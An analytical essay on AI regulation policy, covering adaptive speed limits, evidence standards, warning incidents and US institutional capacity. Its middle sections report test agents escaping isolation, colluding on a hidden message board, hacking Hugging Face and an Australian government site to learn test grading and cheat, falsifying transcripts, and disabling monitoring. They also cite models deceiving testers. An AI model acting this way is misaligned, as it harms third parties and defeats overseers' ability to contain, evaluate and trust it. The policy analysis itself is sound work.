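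The main idea of the proof is that the speed limit always does at least as well for society as the regulator could by running the technology itself. No policy can guarantee more than that, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the company scales up to the limit, society gets exactly what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops short, it must have found the extra risk unattractive or seen some value in keeping its options open. Society is less willing to take risks than the company, so it gains from the restraint too.

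In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then of the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon. Some other policies offer the same guarantee at the outset, for example by adding certain charges or payments below the limit. But the regulator would at some point see a better policy for the remaining time and want to switch. A company that expected the switch could speed up or hold back to influence the new rules.

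These results depend on conditions that may not hold for AI. One is that the regulator can observe the technology's scale. It could count chips or users, but Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. A company that stayed within a limit on training compute could therefore still build a much more capable model. Counting users would miss a model the company keeps for its own research.

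The limit must also be enforceable. In the model, the penalty for exceeding it is infinite, so the company never does. Real companies could hide a training run or move it abroad. The model also has only one company, so it can't show what happens if a rival outside the regulator's reach continues at full speed. And a limit that adapts to evidence needs an agency that can revise it much faster than legislatures usually act.

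The theorems also don't determine how strict the limit should be today. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that open, along with who should set it and how to enforce it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments now "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught us a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Even without that incident, a good outcome would be weak evidence that the risk was worth taking, because reckless choices sometimes turn out well.

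### When delay becomes more expensive

Speed limits rely on regulators always being able to slow things down later, which gets harder with time for some dangers. Climate policy has the same difficulty, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries while scientists are still learning how much damage it will do. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares how fast people learn with how fast the climate changes. Waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but they should pay extra to act early if they learn slowly and the climate might soon pass a tipping point.

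*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI, treating it as a complex system of many interacting parts in which a small failure can spread. One flawed model may run in thousands of products, and if some of those products control power or water supplies, a fault could pass from one network to the next.

Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for intervening in such systems may get weaker as evidence accumulates, because the measure loses its effect in the meantime. People usually expect more evidence to strengthen the case. For example, closing a border can keep an infection out of a country when there are few cases, but does much less once the infection is everywhere. By the time officials are sure that closing the border was justified, the infection may have spread too widely for the closure to still be justified.

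They add that the harm from delay tends to multiply, while the cost of acting early often just adds up. To see the strength and limits of this argument, suppose a safeguard costs 5 a month, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault whose damage starts at 1 and doubles every month until someone introduces the safeguard.

| Months of delay | Saved on safeguards | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 0.8 |
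| 6 | 30 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 45 | 51 |
| 12 | 60 | 410 |

A six-month delay saves money, so an official who judged the policy at that point would see no reason to change it. But a year's delay costs almost seven times what it saves.

Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes act on incomplete information. If interim safety tests suggest that a model has a dangerous ability, a regulator might tighten its standards before the final results arrive. But they limit this to risks that spread quickly through connected systems, and say that AI in closed settings is probably less dangerous. The argument therefore applies much more to an agent with access to the electricity grid than to a program that reads X-rays in a single hospital. It also depends on early action imposing little burden, which may be true of extra safeguards on one model but would not be true of a long halt to all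 frontier development.

Epidemic research qualifies the analogy in another way. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* considers measures that a population can sustain only for a limited time, so timing matters a great deal. Other research it cites finds that officials sometimes do best to delay a measure while they learn more about the disease. However, in a fast-growing epidemic such as early COVID-19, there is effectively no time to learn before deciding, and officials can wait only after strong measures have suppressed the spread. If AI risks grew that fast, a temporary limit could give people time to gather evidence.

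### The dispute over evidence-based policy

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he said that AI regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, many of them prominent AI researchers, argued similarly in a 2024 article that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies. This is close to Rinehart's position, since such policies are hard to undo.

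Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting too high a standard of evidence can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies control much of what the public knows about AI and have reasons to withhold the worst of it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers couldn't learn from it. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court, so the evidence a government is waiting for may never be recorded.

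The evidence that does appear can also mislead. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that these successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

They also describe how industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco and helped organise its campaign of denial, later broke with the company and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

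The tobacco comparison shows that people can abuse calls for evidence, but it doesn't show that those who make such calls about AI are wrong. Tobacco turned out to be dangerous, but a critic could list feared technologies that proved harmless. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not list. The article later added a general note that some authors had other affiliations. Readers should have been told about the ties, but the ties don't refute the article's argument.

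The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply is the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

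In the worked example, suppose the chance of harm is 15 per cent and a period of testing would expose a harmful technology only 40 per cent of the time. The best choice is then to deploy now, which is worth 2. If a disclosure rule that bans nothing raised the detection rate to 80 per cent, the best choice would be to wait for the results, which would be worth 5.5. The rule is therefore worth adopting if its burdens come to less than 3.5.

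Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures and compare which of them seven jurisdictions had as of February 2025. The European Union had nine in full and five in part. The United States had only one in full, a government institute for AI safety. American states have since added some of the others, as California did with SB 53.

Some companies object that the measures would be a burden, and others fear that they would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. They add that if disclosure does lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded people. The second reply is strong, but the first is weaker because a badly designed reporting rule can occupy safety staff with forms that reveal little. They also call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible"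 compared with AI's risks, which is plausible for registering a model but less so for all fifteen measures together.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The 2024 article also called for a registry of models and for incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in either. Rinehart, who wants early detection, has reason to support some of the same measures. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it limits what companies may build. No single standard of proof can be right for every danger. If the harm in the worked example were 1,000 instead of 100, deploying now would be better than waiting only if the chance of harm was below 1 in 101. A 2 per cent risk would then be a good reason to delay, even though the harm would be far from proven.

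## Whether accidents prompt the right action in time

Many people who doubt that governments will act on forecasts expect them to act after an accident. A warning incident is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action. It would give lawmakers evidence and voters a reason to care, so anyone who felt sure of getting one might see little need to press for rules beforehand. That confidence rests on four premises:

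1. An incident happens before any catastrophe.
2. People recognise what it reveals about the danger.
3. They act while action can still help.
4. The action fits the danger.

Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 60 per cent chance of recognising an incident as a warning, that they then act in time in half of cases, and that half of those actions fit the danger. A single incident would have a 15 per cent chance of prompting a good response. Five incidents, each with the same independent chance, would have a 56 per cent chance of prompting at least one good response. But if every ignored incident halved the chance for the next one, that figure would fall to about 26 per cent. The effect of repeated warnings therefore depends heavily on whether people learn from them or get used to them.

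### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. It had relaxed the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI meant to isolate the AI agents from one another and from the internet, but many got around both restrictions. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which began on 11 July.

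Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it discovered that the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI (2026) admitted this publicly on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

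Government bodies took longer to respond. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Both had already volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent the two companies subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and marketing.

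California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

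| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents were responsible | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their investigations | 46 |
| By 9 October | The European Commission has sent its first requests for information | 90 |
| 14 October | The FTC sends its subpoenas | 95 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 |
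| 4 December | The Commission is still assessing the companies' replies | 146 |

### Whether a warning comes before catastrophe

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot", and there have been many others. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests.

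Warnings about agents escaping from tests have come well before any catastrophe. We can learn much less from them about other dangers. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, the first visible event might be the outbreak.

Warnings also depend on AI failing where people can see it. The July attack was conspicuous because hundreds of agents worked for days inside another company's systems. But METR found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. Hugging Face might not have noticed agents that were better at altering records. The abilities that make AI more dangerous can therefore also make a warning less likely, and visible failures by today's models are weak evidence that later models will fail as visibly.

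### Whether people recognise it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, expect people to explain small warnings away. Their online supplement *The Lemoine Effect* is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed in 2022 for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it because the technology is still weak. When the technology improves, the alarm is harder to raise again because everyone has learned to think of it as foolish.

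Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples of warnings that changed little. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the people testing them, and a research system built by Sakana AI tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. They accept that these systems were not dangerous, but argue that there may never be an obvious line between a harmless failure and a serious one, so a government that waits for unmistakable evidence may wait too long.

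Events inside OpenAI fit this argument fairly well. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July, agents overloaded a shared system until it failed. Security staff repaired it, and the repair happened to erase the message board. The tests then resumed. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the failure did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Its staff had most of the relevant facts six weeks before the attack, but nobody with authority had put them together.

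Outsiders disagreed about what the attack meant. According to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, some took OpenAI's admission as a confession, while others suspected the company of advertising how powerful its models were. Sceptics could also point out that OpenAI had told the models to attempt complex attacks, so the agents had done roughly what the test asked but to the wrong target. However, METR found from the agents' recorded reasoning that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, which counts against this reading.

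The first official explanation was partly wrong too. In July OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR later found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was marked, because they expected the marking system to catch them cheating. OpenAI had never switched on its check for cheating. A regulator acting on the July explanation might have ordered companies to guard their answer keys better, which would have done little about agents trying to deceive their examiners.

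Still, the prediction that people would shrug off accidents has held up badly since July. Prosecutors, regulators and the White House all responded, and their demands grew as companies disclosed more incidents, whereas the Lemoine effect would lead us to expect the opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares did allow that a sufficiently blatant warning might have a major effect. Five months is also too short to tell whether officials will stay alarmed if such incidents become routine.

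### Whether they act in time

OpenAI acted first, quarantining the model that had led the attack, delaying its largest training runs and tightening the isolation of its tests. But in October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which suggests that the summer reforms had left serious gaps.

The authorities acted fairly quickly for legal investigations. The FTC opened its probe over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives in late October, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). But the authorities were slow compared with the pace of AI progress. If the length of task leading models can handle doubles every four months, it doubled between the attack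 and California's lawsuit.

Most of these steps also seek information or penalties for past conduct, and have not yet made companies test their models more safely. The White House has gone furthest, with its SI Force, which set the deadline for hiring outside auditors, ordering AI companies in October to report incidents immediately and repair the damage. The European Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

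A government can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard about. On 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke publicly about an OpenAI agent's break-in at a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, dates the breach to June, while *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Albanese dated it to 18 July. Either way, the public didn't learn of the breach for more than two months.

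The direct harm seems to have been small. The agent reached some non-public files, but the site held aggregate figures on health spending, and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese saying that nobody believed it had accessed personal information. The delay angered him more. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and he complained directly to its chief executive, Sam Altman. The incident may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

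OpenAI may not be to blame for the whole delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that also reveal delays in Canberra. But in late July, while it was still reviewing what else its agents had done, OpenAI said it would notify the owners of affected services directly, and the Australian government waited until September for notice. If the agent had disrupted medical payments, for example, officials would have been looking for the cause without knowing that the agent was involved.

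### Whether the action fits the danger

People can recognise an accident, act within months and still choose badly. The response to the drug thalidomide was fast and mostly sensible, but part of it had little to do with the accident.

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe malformations. The United States had very few of these cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve the drug. Even so, the company seeking to sell it there had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for loosely supervised trials.

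Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating the drug industry, mostly over high prices and useless products, and his reform bill was close to failure in the summer of 1962. In July a newspaper told the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. Congress passed a version of the bill, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the story appeared.

Some of the new law fitted the accident closely. Companies now needed patients' consent for trials and the agency's explicit approval before selling a drug, whereas previously they could sell it if the agency didn't object in time. But the law also required proof that a drug worked, a rule carried over from Kefauver's bill. That rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

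The requirement did some good, since a review of older medicines eventually found about a thousand products to be ineffective. But in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that companies had introduced fewer than half as many new drugs as they would have if earlier market trends had continued, and he blamed the law. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries saw one too. A later comparison found a steeper fall in the United States than in Britain, so the law probably explains some of the decline but not all.

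The response to the Fukushima accident suited the problem much less well. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded a nuclear power plant on Japan's coast, and three reactors melted down. Japan attributes one death to the radiation and about 2,300 deaths in the surrounding prefecture to the hardships of evacuation and displacement. Over the following year Japan took all its reactors out of service, and most stayed shut for years. Germany, which has no comparable tsunami risk, closed eight of its seventeen reactors almost immediately and set a date for closing the rest.

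Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied how Japan's nuclear shutdown affected electricity prices and deaths. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels and raised electricity prices by as much as 38 per cent in some regions, but by much less in regions that had relied less on nuclear power. The researchers could therefore compare the effects of equally cold weather at different prices in Japan's 21 largest cities. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. The researchers estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28 per cent of the population, so the national figure would be around 4,600 if the rest of the country reacted in the same way.

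In Germany the main harm came from dirtier air. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to train a statistical model that predicted how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total annual cost was $12 billion. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion, still mostly from pollution deaths.

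The German closures would have saved lives overall only if they had removed an enormous risk. United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that the Chernobyl disaster might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. To match the 1,100 deaths a year from pollution, the closed German reactors would have had to cause a disaster on that scale about every four years. Some estimates for Chernobyl are far higher, but even a disaster that killed 60,000 people would have had to happen about every 55 years.

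If we count all harm, the German response probably backfired. Supporters can argue that the closures strengthened the political case for wind and solar power, whose growth the study takes as given, and reduced the risk of an accident that would make land uninhabitable. These are real benefits, but they would have to be very large to outweigh the deaths.

Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato gave a much larger figure in 2019, estimating that Japan and Germany could have prevented about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal power instead of nuclear power. This figure needs more caution because it compares the shutdowns with a better policy than just leaving the reactors on. The number would be smaller if the reactors had stayed on without that extra effort to cut coal.

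The responses to the Hugging Face attack have a different weakness. Most of the available legal tools were made for products on sale, but the model that led the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A law that required approval only before release would not have covered it. The FTC is using its powers against deceptive business practices, although the agents' victim was another company, not a misled customer. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption protects a company whose test breaks into someone else's computers. Officials might still get useful results from these tools, but they could easily end up punishing a misleading statement about safety without addressing the unsafe testing.

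People also draw different lessons from the attack. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues for a ban now instead of waiting for another warning. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety needs openness and broad access for defenders. OpenAI promised better safeguards, and slower gains in capability where necessary. All three held similar views before July, much as Kefauver had a bill about ineffective drugs before anyone in Congress had heard of thalidomide.

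### What would make a response fit

Prompt reporting would help most with incidents like the Medicare breach, where the company knew something the victim needed to know. But if a deadline such as New York's 72 hours starts when a company discovers an incident, it doesn't help when the company fails to notice one. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Reporting rules therefore need to come with a duty to monitor internal tests or outside evaluators stationed inside the company.

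Someone independent also needs to examine the reports. The Decoder describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the findings. METR's work on the July attack shows that investigating by invitation is useful but limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI without pay, though they accepted about $400,000 of free computing, and they corrected the public account of the agents' motives. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Their remit did not include the warning signs in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned reforms. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid deterring other companies from inviting investigators.

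Lawsuits make that problem harder. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures against it, and other companies may conclude that they should disclose less. But voluntary openness has limits, since California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. American aviation offers a partial solution. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a crash, but it can't punish anyone. Its reports are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue using other evidence. An equivalent board for AI would have the legal power to obtain evidence that METR lacked, and companies would have less reason to fear its findings.

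Plans drafted beforehand matter because after an accident, politicians tend to use whatever is ready. This can go wrong, as when Germany responded to Fukushima by reviving a 2002 law to phase out nuclear power, which the government had weakened only months before the accident. A plan should therefore be tied to a particular kind of failure and specify when it ends. For example, if a company's agents break into an outside system, a law could require the company to suspend similar tests until an independent investigator confirms that it can contain the agents. The order would lapse after 90 days unless a regulator renewed it.

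It should also cover what people will need during the emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models blocked the work, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face fuller access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders. AI companies could arrange such access for hospitals, banks and power grid operators before the next attack.

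## Preparing institutions and the public before imposing limits

Emergency plans are one part of a broader strategy that Winter and Bullock call "radical optionality". Governments would build up knowledge, staff and legal powers early but put off most restrictions until they know more. Winter and Bullock oppose both leaving AI to the market and imposing strict rules now, such as a licensing system like the one for new drugs. They call the strategy "radical" because they want governments to spend almost unlimited money on preparation, provided it hardly slows innovation.

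### Four assumptions

The argument starts from four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI might really arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to handle its benefits and risks.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Winter and Bullock don't defend the ten-year possibility, but the evidence for it is fairly good. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. That would not guarantee a new industrial revolution, and IFP accepts that full automation might only sustain the current pace of progress.

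Preparation can still be worth funding even if it will probably fail, though. Suppose a government spends $84 million on preparation and there is a 95 per cent chance that it achieves nothing. The spending breaks even if success would be worth about $1.7 billion, which is tiny for a change on this scale. Winter and Bullock say such spending would pay for itself a thousand times over, which would require success to be worth about $1.7 trillion, or roughly a twentieth of annual US output. But the same calculation would justify almost any inexpensive measure, so a government can't use it to choose between them. It also leaves out the demand for experts and legislators' attention, which are much scarcer than money.

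Uncertainty about a risk is a reason to postpone only the rules that address that risk. By the summer of 2026, people knew a good deal about AI's hacking abilities and much less about what would happen if AI ran its own research. A government could reasonably require hacking tests immediately while it continued to study automated research.

Winter and Bullock defend the need for oversight by pointing out that nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. This proves less than it seems to, because computers also have military uses, and the United States has mostly managed them with export controls and industry-specific rules. A sceptic could agree that AI needs some oversight but mean only measures like these.

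A determined government can build a team to test AI models in about a year. Britain announced a taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023, and by May 2024 its successor, the AI Safety Institute, had published test results for five leading models. But few governments have been that determined, and legal powers usually take longer to establish, so the claim that capacity takes years to build is partly right.

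### What each tool makes possible

Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency duties, which make companies publish information, from reporting duties, which make them give it to a government agency in confidence. Publication lets academics and campaigners check a company's safety plans. Confidential reports can go into more detail because they don't give away trade secrets or help attackers.

| Tool | What a government learns | What it can do later |
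|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | How companies say they manage risks | Turn the best existing practice into a rule, and hold companies to their word |
| Incident reporting | What goes wrong, and how often | Warn victims and aim rules at real failures |
| Government testing | What models can do, measured in the same way for every company | Set a threshold for a rule and check who has crossed it |
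| Embedded evaluators | How companies use unreleased models, and whether safeguards work in practice | Step in before a release, or when there will never be one |
| Whistleblower protection | What companies hide or overlook | Know where to investigate |

The SAFE AI Act would place embedded evaluators in AI companies. They would address the largest gap in the other tools, since a company's published plan need not describe what its agents have done recently. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could have told a regulator about the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But evaluators who work in a company's offices for years may start to see things as the company does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and to keep them independent it normally moves each one within seven years.

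Whistleblower laws can miss dangerous conduct that is legal. Winter and Bullock give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. A company that released such a model without warning would probably not have broken any law. California protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, but its SB 53 protects those who report catastrophic risks only if their job is to deal with such risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would protect people who report "substantial and specific" dangers to the public even if nobody has broken a law. American railway workers already have a similar protection.

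IFP turns much of this into 23 recommendations for the US government. It wants them to target serious and irreversible harms, do little to slow the spread of existing AI, and be worthwhile even if automated research proves harmless. IFP also wants them to avoid penalising cautious companies and countries or creating a regulator that is likely to be misused.

| Aim | Recommendations | Example |
|---|---|---|
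| Transparency about automated research | 2 | A law on incident reporting and whistleblowers |
| Government capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for the federal testing centre |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for periods of rapid capability gains |
| Verification technology | 6 | A data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify |
| Resilience | 2 | Stronger defences against cyberattacks and disease |
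| A longer American lead | 7 | Tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking machines |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

The work on verification could matter most for later restrictions, because regulators would need verification tools to enforce a speed limit and countries would need them to check one another's compliance with a treaty. Engineers need time to build these tools, and emergency legislation can't speed that up.

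The list also includes tighter export controls, which are an immediate restriction on foreign buyers rather than preparation. IFP defends them as a way to gain time, but a government that adopted the whole list would restrict some people early and others late.

### What the United States has built

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

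1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This is a sensible design for the failure at OpenAI, where the people who knew about the message board were not the people who could have stopped the tests. It does much less for the government, because the findings go to the company's own board and the accord creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only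 "a start".

Winter and Bullock anticipated something like the accord when they considered the objection that private governance is enough. They reply that even the best-known proposals for private regulators rely on a competent government office to license and supervise those regulators. The accord has private auditors but no such office. The administration has since gone further and given frontier developers a deadline for hiring outside auditors, but an auditor the company chooses and pays may hesitate to be strict unless someone oversees it.

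The obvious candidate for that job is a small centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and it later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before taking its current name. Major developers have voluntary agreements (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) that let it test their models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons.

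An executive order of 2 June 2026 added to this testing. It created classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a government review before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary. The review can last up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90, but the White House withdrew it after Sacks objected, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The administration finished the detailed framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

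The centre is short of money and stable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. IFP's proposed $84 million would roughly match the British budget. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform. CIO Dive reports that the centre's parent agency took down its announcement of new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

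Some work continues. In October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law. Winter and Bullock consider legal status and proper funding the first step towards federal testing.

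Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Supporters of closer ties hope they will bring more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry.

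The secrecy matters even if the tests are excellent. A president who receives the results privately has more options, but Congress and the states, which write the laws, do not. Voters also can't tell whether the president ignored a warning. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence." The centre could publish summaries that leave out the details an attacker would want.

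### From transparency to binding tests

In June 2026 Amodei explained why Anthropic had backed transparency first and binding rules only later. While the dangers were unclear, developers would disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Legislators could then use that evidence to write narrow laws against the most worrying risks. Anthropic therefore supported state transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

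He had learned from the company's safety policy how a fixed list of requirements can fail. He says that requirements of little importance can easily take 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the largest risks aren't on the list. When this happens, a legislature can't revise a statute as easily as a company can revise its policy.

Amodei now wants rules modelled on aviation. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release only if the tests showed an unacceptable risk from one of these dangers. The law would also include protections against political favouritism.

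This sequence is reasonable, but nothing so far shows that transparency laws supply the evidence it depends on. Amodei's main example of a danger that had become undeniable is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which his own company built and tested. California's law had been in force for only about five months, and those of New York and Illinois had not taken effect. The proposed compute threshold could also miss models that gain much of their ability after initial training. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count and update that definition, which should stay useful longer than a number in a statute.

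### Adapting to AI that people already have

Governments can also prepare society to live with dangerous capabilities. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves and colleagues argue that controlling what AI can do, or who can use it, gets harder as the cost of building any given capability falls and more developers can afford it. Society therefore also has to reduce the harm that a capability causes once people have it. They divide this work into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage.

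Take criminals who use AI to break into hospitals' computers and demand a ransom:

- **Avoid:** police pursue the gangs, and governments ban ransom payments so that attacks earn less.
- **Defend:** hospitals use AI to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers do.
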